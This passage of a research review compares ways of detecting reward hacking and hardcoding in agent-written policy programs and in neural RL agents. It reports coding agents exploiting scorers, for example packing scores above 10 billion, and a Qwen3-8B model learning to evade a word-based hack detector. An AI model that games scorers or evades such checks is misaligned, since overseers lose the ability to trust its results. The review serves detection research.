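Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested automatic review in a setting closer to policy refinement. Their system, Vesper, searches for programs that pack 26 circles into a unit square, and the score is the sum of the radii. After the scorer runs a candidate, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper never uses a flagged program as the parent of a new one.

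The reviewer flagged an average of 7.8% of GPT-5.2-Codex's candidate programs in one setup and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the programs by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more hacks, although they compared only two models, with two runs per setup.

The percentages are based on the reviewer's verdicts, and the study has no independent labels for checking those verdicts for misses and false alarms. Indirect evidence suggests that the reviewer caught the blatant cases. GPT-5.2-Codex's highest recorded scores were above 10 billion without the reviewer, but no reported best score was above 2.636 when the reviewer was used, which is close to the best known packings.

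A one-line check would have caught the same impossible scores. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to $\sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$. After Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 from the runs without a reviewer, the best remaining score in each setup was at least as high as in the matching run with a reviewer. The reviewer might have helped more on a task where exploits produce believable scores. In Cleanup, for example, the strongest attacks on the simulator earned exactly the maximum possible reward, so an upper limit would not have rejected them.

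No published study seems to have asked people to audit policy programs for gaming and counted what they missed. In the closest work, the audit by Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, a language model searched the programs and found the recalled maze, but they give no error rate. To measure one, researchers could plant known gaming in some policy programs and mix them with honest programs that look similar. They would need to include some tuned constants that still work on new seeds and some that don't, since reading the code is most likely to fail in these cases.

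### How much code there is to read

A policy can become so large that reading it takes hours. The strategy code that coding agents split off from Gallego's Craftax program spans seven files and contains 149 rules, 152 helper definitions and 24 answers to queries from the program's general routines. The program checks the rules in order of priority and takes the action from the first one that applies, so a rule's effect depends on those above it. At two minutes for each rule and helper, a single reading would take about ten hours. That excludes reading the general routines and checking how the rules interact, which could mean examining up to 11,026 pairs.

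Two rounds of the program's development produced 152 candidate edits, of which Gallego kept nine. A person might manage to read the final version carefully, and that could be enough to decide whether to trust it. But that review would come too late to protect the search, because an exploit may already have displaced the legitimate programs, as happened in the transaction-scheduling runs.

Language models can read every candidate, but the run then produces fewer of them. With GPT-5.2-Codex, no database and the same token budget, Vesper produced an average of 338 candidates per run with the reviewer and 452 without it. The reviewer was the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so a loop that used its strongest model for reviewing would probably lose more candidates.

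Reading everything does not mean catching everything. Suppose a judge misses one hack in six, as GPT-5 did on EvilGenie, and a run produces ten separate exploits. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one exploit gets through is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 0.84.$$

Missing even one exploit may be a problem, because selection can spread it to other candidates. Reviewers would probably catch all copies of the same exploit or miss them all, so the chance of missing one depends more on how many different exploits appear than on how many candidates contain them.

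Another way to save reading is to screen the code with simple rules first. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, used rules that searched for suspicious commands, edits to tests and claims of success. The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and a language-model judge confirmed 31 of those as hacks, so 94% of the flags were false alarms. Many came from ordinary debugging, new tests or correct handling of boundary cases. The screen reduced the number of runs the judge had to check by 78%, but the judge would never have seen a hack that matched no rule.

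*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) combines the two methods differently, on a benchmark where agents must rebuild a program without copying it. Pattern searches look for signs such as copied libraries and download commands, but Claude Sonnet 5 judges every run and receives any matches as hints. It is told to expect most matches to be false alarms and to require concrete evidence for a verdict of hacking. Detection therefore doesn't depend on the patterns finding every case, but the model still has to read every run.

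### Editing a suspected cause and rerunning the program

Readable code also helps when reading alone can't settle the question, because an experimenter can change one passage and rerun the program. Poudel and colleagues did this by restoring the missing slice in the cache policies, which showed how much of each score came from the exploit.

The same method works for a number that nobody can judge by eye, such as the walking robot's threshold. Let $\pi_{0.22}$ and $\pi_{0.29}$ be two programs that differ only in that number, $S$ the development seeds and $T$ a set of fresh seeds. The experimenter compares

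$$\hat{J}_S(\pi_{0.22}) - \hat{J}_S(\pi_{0.29}) \quad\text{with}\quad \hat{J}_T(\pi_{0.22}) - \hat{J}_T(\pi_{0.29}).$$

A large gain on $S$ and almost none on $T$ would suggest that the new value is fitted to the development seeds. Running both versions on the same fresh seeds makes the comparison more precise. Suppose each run either succeeds or fails, and the two versions have different results on one seed in ten. With 400 fresh seeds, the standard error of the difference in success rates is then about 1.6 percentage points. If each version ran on a separate set of 400 seeds, with success rates near 50%, it would be about 3.5 points.

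Testing every number this way could take a lot of computing time, and numbers can depend on each other. For example, lowering one threshold may help only because an earlier edit raised another. But the experimenter doesn't need a theory about why a value works, and knows exactly what changed between the two runs.

An edit can also repair a program once someone knows what it depends on. Zhang and colleagues wrote programs for four grid games in which the player sees a 7-by-7 area. When they changed the view to a 5-by-5 area or the full grid, success fell from 100% to between 0% and 11%, largely because the programs misread the new observations. The coding agent revised each program once, without running the game, and success rose to at least 98.7%.

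Such repairs can make a program worse. On one StarCraft map, the original program won 97.7% of battles when its units could see further than before, but the version revised for the longer range won only 71.3%. The revision may have looked reasonable in the code, and the drop was discovered only by rerunning the program.

### Comparing versions

Programs also let researchers check exactly where two versions behave differently. Gallego's software records the action a reference program takes at every decision, runs a new version in the same worlds and reports a failure at the first mismatch. If an edit is meant to take effect only from a certain floor, the software can confirm that the program acts the same until the player reaches it.

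The coding agents relied on this check when they separated the strategy from the general routines. The separation took less than two hours and put 95% of the references to particular floors in the strategy rules. This made the program easier to audit, because someone looking for tricks tied to one floor would know where to start. The check cannot show whether the behaviour is legitimate, since an exploit that survives the reorganisation also produces identical actions.

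The same comparison could help find hardcoding. An experimenter could remove a suspicious branch and compare the program's actions with and without it, on both the development seeds and fresh ones. If the branch affects many development episodes and no fresh ones, it is probably tied to the development seeds. A rule for a rare emergency might also have no effect on a small fresh set, so the experimenter would need enough fresh episodes for that emergency to occur.

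Deshpande and colleagues' result with grouped transcripts suggests that language-model reviewers might also benefit from comparisons. Their groups were not successive versions of one program, so it remains to be tested whether reviewers would miss fewer exploits if they saw a program beside its parent.

### Checks on every revision

Static checks inspect code without running it, so a loop can apply them to every new version with little computation. In the part of the Craftax study that turns lists of goals into rules, Gallego used them to bar the generated code from reading seeds or results, using outside files, changing the record of completed goals, or behaving differently according to a goal's name. Gallego also reviewed the source by hand but does not report how many programs either method rejected.

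These bans suit static checks because they concern specific operations. A check can find a call that opens a file far more easily than it can decide whether 2.8 is a good retreat distance. But even a ban on writing to the simulator is hard to enforce from the code's text, as the two versions of `spot` show.

A check can also become less reliable if its result affects which programs survive. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty from a detector that looked only at which words appeared in the files. Among the model's passing attempts, the detector at first ranked gamed ones above honest ones 96% of the time. By step 240 this had fallen to 14%, and 46% of passing attempts were again shortcuts. The new shortcuts contained few comments, and comments had apparently helped the detector recognise the old ones. A penalty based on the changes to the tests and the test values in the code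 remained effective for the same 240 steps.

A refinement loop doesn't change the model's weights, but it could have a similar effect through selection, because it removes the exploits that the check catches and keeps the ones it misses in the archive. Error messages can speed this up. Gallego's loop for Gathering and Cleanup returns the syntax checker's message to the model, which helps it fix accidental errors but could also help it reword a forbidden operation so that it passes. A designer can reduce the risk by reserving one check or reviewer for the finished program, as with held-out seeds.

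## How gaming is found in neural agents

Researchers found shortcuts in neural policies long before language models wrote policy programs. They had no code to read, so they altered the game, mapped which parts of the screen affected a network's output, interpreted the numbers inside the network, or built agents that had to make decisions through a few readable steps.

### Overfitting to the training levels

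Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much neural policies depend on the levels they train on. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the right end. A seed fixes each level, so they could train networks on a limited set of levels and test them on new ones. One network design gave these results, averaged over five runs of 256 million steps each:

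| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

A network trained on only 100 levels plays each one thousands of times. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward on those levels, including reactions to details unique to one level. The gap between the two columns is the neural counterpart of evaluation overfitting. In a maze game, even networks trained on 32,000 mazes did about 6 points worse on new ones.

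When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels, the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or covering random patches of the screen, narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. Making the agents' actions more random during training helped more.

### New levels with the same accident

Testing an agent on new levels can reveal that it relies on an incidental feature only if that feature varies between levels. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of both training and test levels, so a network could succeed on all of them without looking for the coin.

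In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it trained on.

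Goal misgeneralization is closer to hardcoding than to specification gaming, because the network relies on a fact about the coin's position that holds in only one version of the game. It is not specification gaming in the strict sense, since the reward was correct and the agent's score falls once the coin moves.

In the original levels, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same return, so the network learns whichever is easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches it by accident in about 55% of the altered levels, it loses reward in only about 0.9% of its training episodes (0.02 × 0.45). A difference that small was enough to change what the network learned over millions of steps, but someone comparing two finished policies on a few hundred mixed levels could easily miss it.

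The altered levels don't have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also found coins elsewhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had been placed across quite a large region during training.

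### Watching an agent play

An agent's success rate can hide a wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it, so its higher rate probably just reflects that it was better at staying alive.

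Even when an agent has clearly learned the wrong goal, several wrong goals may fit its behavior. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested which it had learned by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The network also has a critic, an output that predicts future reward and guides training. Its prediction was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to it. Someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have been wrong about what it did next.

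Watching an agent play can also fail to reveal gaming at all. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. The pixels revealed the action a strong player would choose to some networks, but were random for a control group. Both groups learned to imitate the strong player and reached at least human scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

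### Saliency maps

Greydanus and colleagues could tell the two groups apart with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. To make one, they blurred a small area around each point and measured how much the output changed:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij}) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is the current frame, $I'_{ij}$ the same frame blurred around the point $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ the network's raw scores for the possible actions. The maps of the networks with useful hints lit up at the hint pixels, and those of the control networks did not.

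They also showed 31 students videos of one network from each group and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 11 students chose the control network, and with the maps, 18 did. The other 13 still chose the wrong network or couldn't tell, although this was an easy case because the hints appeared in a part of the screen where a sound policy would have no reason to look. A map is much harder to interpret when the shortcut involves an object that a good player might also watch.

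Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers, and only three of those claims came with further experiments. They then tested three typical claims by changing the state of the game.

Researchers had claimed that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, citing the tunnel's brightness on saliency maps as evidence. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall of bricks sideways, the tunnel remained, but its brightness changed with its position. The brightness therefore did not show that the agent had learned a general concept of a tunnel.

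Another test looked at possible hardcoding in Amidar, a game where the player has to cover a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. The game is deterministic, so the network might have been using the score as a clock to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, and it often died early, but the score stayed about as bright in every case. The network depended on the score in some way, but the map did not show how, or how much. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot establish them.

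### Features inside a CoinRun network

A saliency map shows which parts of the screen a network is sensitive to, but not what it detects there. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for features inside a CoinRun network that failed only about one in 200 levels. They grouped the activity of one layer into a few patterns and found the screenshots in which each pattern was strongest. Some patterns responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

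They tested this interpretation by editing the weights. If $a$ is the layer's activity at one point and $v$ the direction that represents buzzsaws, the edit replaces $a$ with

$$a - \frac{v^\top a}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v,$$

which removes the buzzsaw signal and keeps the rest. In tests on 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. That is good evidence that the feature detects buzzsaws. But when Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, the failure rate was 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. Someone who removed a shortcut from a network in this way might leave part of it in place.

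They also trained networks on only 100 levels. The features responded to irrelevant background objects, and the prediction of future reward rose smoothly as the agent advanced. This suggests that the network had memorised how long each level would take. Two researchers judged whether the features of several networks made sense. On average, they accepted 20% of the features in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and for one of the 100-level networks, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%.

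If the pattern holds more widely, the networks that have memorised the most are the hardest to interpret. But memorisation can make a policy program easier to interpret, since a stored list of moves is easier to recognise than almost any general strategy.

### Concept bottlenecks and the Pong opponent

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that are partly readable from the start. Each agent receives a list of objects with properties such as position and colour, and fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from the relations. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The design is called a concept bottleneck because every decision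 has to pass through concepts that people have defined.

In Pong, the tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on the position of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent but let it keep playing, their agent's score fell to the level of random play.

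Ordinary neural agents also scored lower when the opponent was hidden. Their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible, so the maps did not show this flaw, which was found in the readable agent. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects. The resulting agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

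In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey, but agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because that earns more points. Removing misleading inputs would not stop this specification gaming, because the fault is in the reward. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for approaching the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

The method depends on having the right concepts. Delfosse and colleagues took the objects from the console's memory, so they avoided most of the difficulty of recognising them on the screen. Their concepts don't cover maze walls, which matter in games like Ms. Pac-Man.

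### Work since 2025

The Pong result led to a larger set of tests. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues changed Atari games in ways that should make them easier or leave them about as hard, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025). In a comparison on 15 games, people who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes did better on 13 of the changed versions. IMPALA, the neural agent that held up best, lost more than half its score on 10 of them. Agents with decision trees lost less than 30% on nine.

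These agents had trained with sticky actions, which stop them from relying on stored routes but evidently not on other shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the environment can expose such shortcuts in a neural policy. However, a failure doesn't always identify the shortcut. A person can easily handle stopped cars, but a network that has never seen one may fail because the screen looks unfamiliar. Hiding the Pong opponent is a more informative test because it removes one suspected cue.

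Other researchers have looked for better units to interpret than single neurons. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a network may represent many more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron mixes parts of several quantities. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the layer's activity as a longer list of features, almost all of which are zero at any moment. Ideally, each feature represents one quantity.

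*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a game-playing agent and measures how often a concept, such as the shape the agent selected, is present when a feature is active. A high rate shows that the feature and concept occur together, but not that the agent uses the feature. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests directly whether robot policies use selected features by switching them off during a task and comparing the drop in success with the drop from switching off random ones. Some of the drops suggested that the policy was sensitive to interference in general, rather than that the feature had one specific job.

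Training that encourages a simple structure can also make a network easier to interpret. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, penalised long connections between neurons. In small grid games, the networks split into separate modules for moving along each axis, and editing the weights confirmed what the modules did. But the penalty also changed the policy. The average return fell moderately, and under strong penalties the networks responded more to the goal and less to obstacles.

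Another approach is to predict a shortcut from the training history without looking inside the network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a certain shape and colour in mazes, then gave them pairs of objects, most of them new combinations. A single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, so the agents' wrong goals were fairly consistent. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different target.

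Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. Colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where agents trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young's model of how such preferences develop also predicted the results of kinds of training it had not been fitted to, but the difference between the two experiments suggests its predictions may not hold in other games.

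### The same questions for programs and networks

| Question | Policy program | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|
| What can people read directly? | Stored moves, coordinates, special cases and calls to the simulator | Very little, unless the agent uses readable concepts |
| What needs an experiment? | Whether tuned numbers and special cases help in new episodes | Almost every claim about what the policy relies on |
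| How can they confirm a suspected cause? | Change the passage and rerun the program | Change the game, or switch off a feature and rerun the network |
| How can they remove it? | Rewrite the passage and test again | Change the training levels, inputs or reward and train again |
| What does inspection cost? | Reading time, which grows with the code | Computing, special tools and expert judgement |

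In Pong, the program that Ahmed and colleagues' language model revised moves its paddle towards the ball's expected position five ticks ahead. Anyone who reads that rule can predict that it would still work with the opponent hidden, provided nothing else in the program depends on the opponent. Researchers had to build a modified game to find out whether the neural agents would still work, and they got the idea for it from a decision tree.

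Both kinds of policy can be easy to test once someone has a precise suspicion, but the test is more exact for a program. Deleting a rule from a program removes it completely, while the edit to the CoinRun network left other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The two kinds differ even more in how gaming can be removed. Hilton and colleagues made the network worse with their edits, as they intended, and left open whether such edits could improve a network. The proven remedies for a network all involve more training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for training levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that always runs to the corner would have high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

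Decision trees fall between neural agents and policy code. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a tree that solved a grid game in which the goal and a pool of lava never moved. Reading the tree showed that it had not learned the general task, and tests with random positions checked this. The remedy was still to train a new tree, which handled the random positions and was also readable.

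Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, argue that an explicit tree must also be short enough for a person to read and work through. They simplify trees step by step and keep a change only if the policy's return is not meaningfully worse. Like Weng's regression checks, this test would accept a shortcut that earns reward.

However, readable agents can be faster to train. Delfosse and colleagues' agents took 7.5 hours on average, compared with 10.8 for the neural agents, although games with many objects could take longer.

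Held-out episodes work equally well for networks and programs, because the test needs only the policy's actions and the resulting score. They also miss the same shortcuts in both. For example, a program that always runs right would pass the original CoinRun levels, just as a network does.

A neural network that receives observations and returns one of a fixed set of actions can exploit a physics error by moving in an unusual way, but unlike a policy program with the necessary access, it can't open a file or overwrite the game's state. Running the program in a separate process removes most of this difference.
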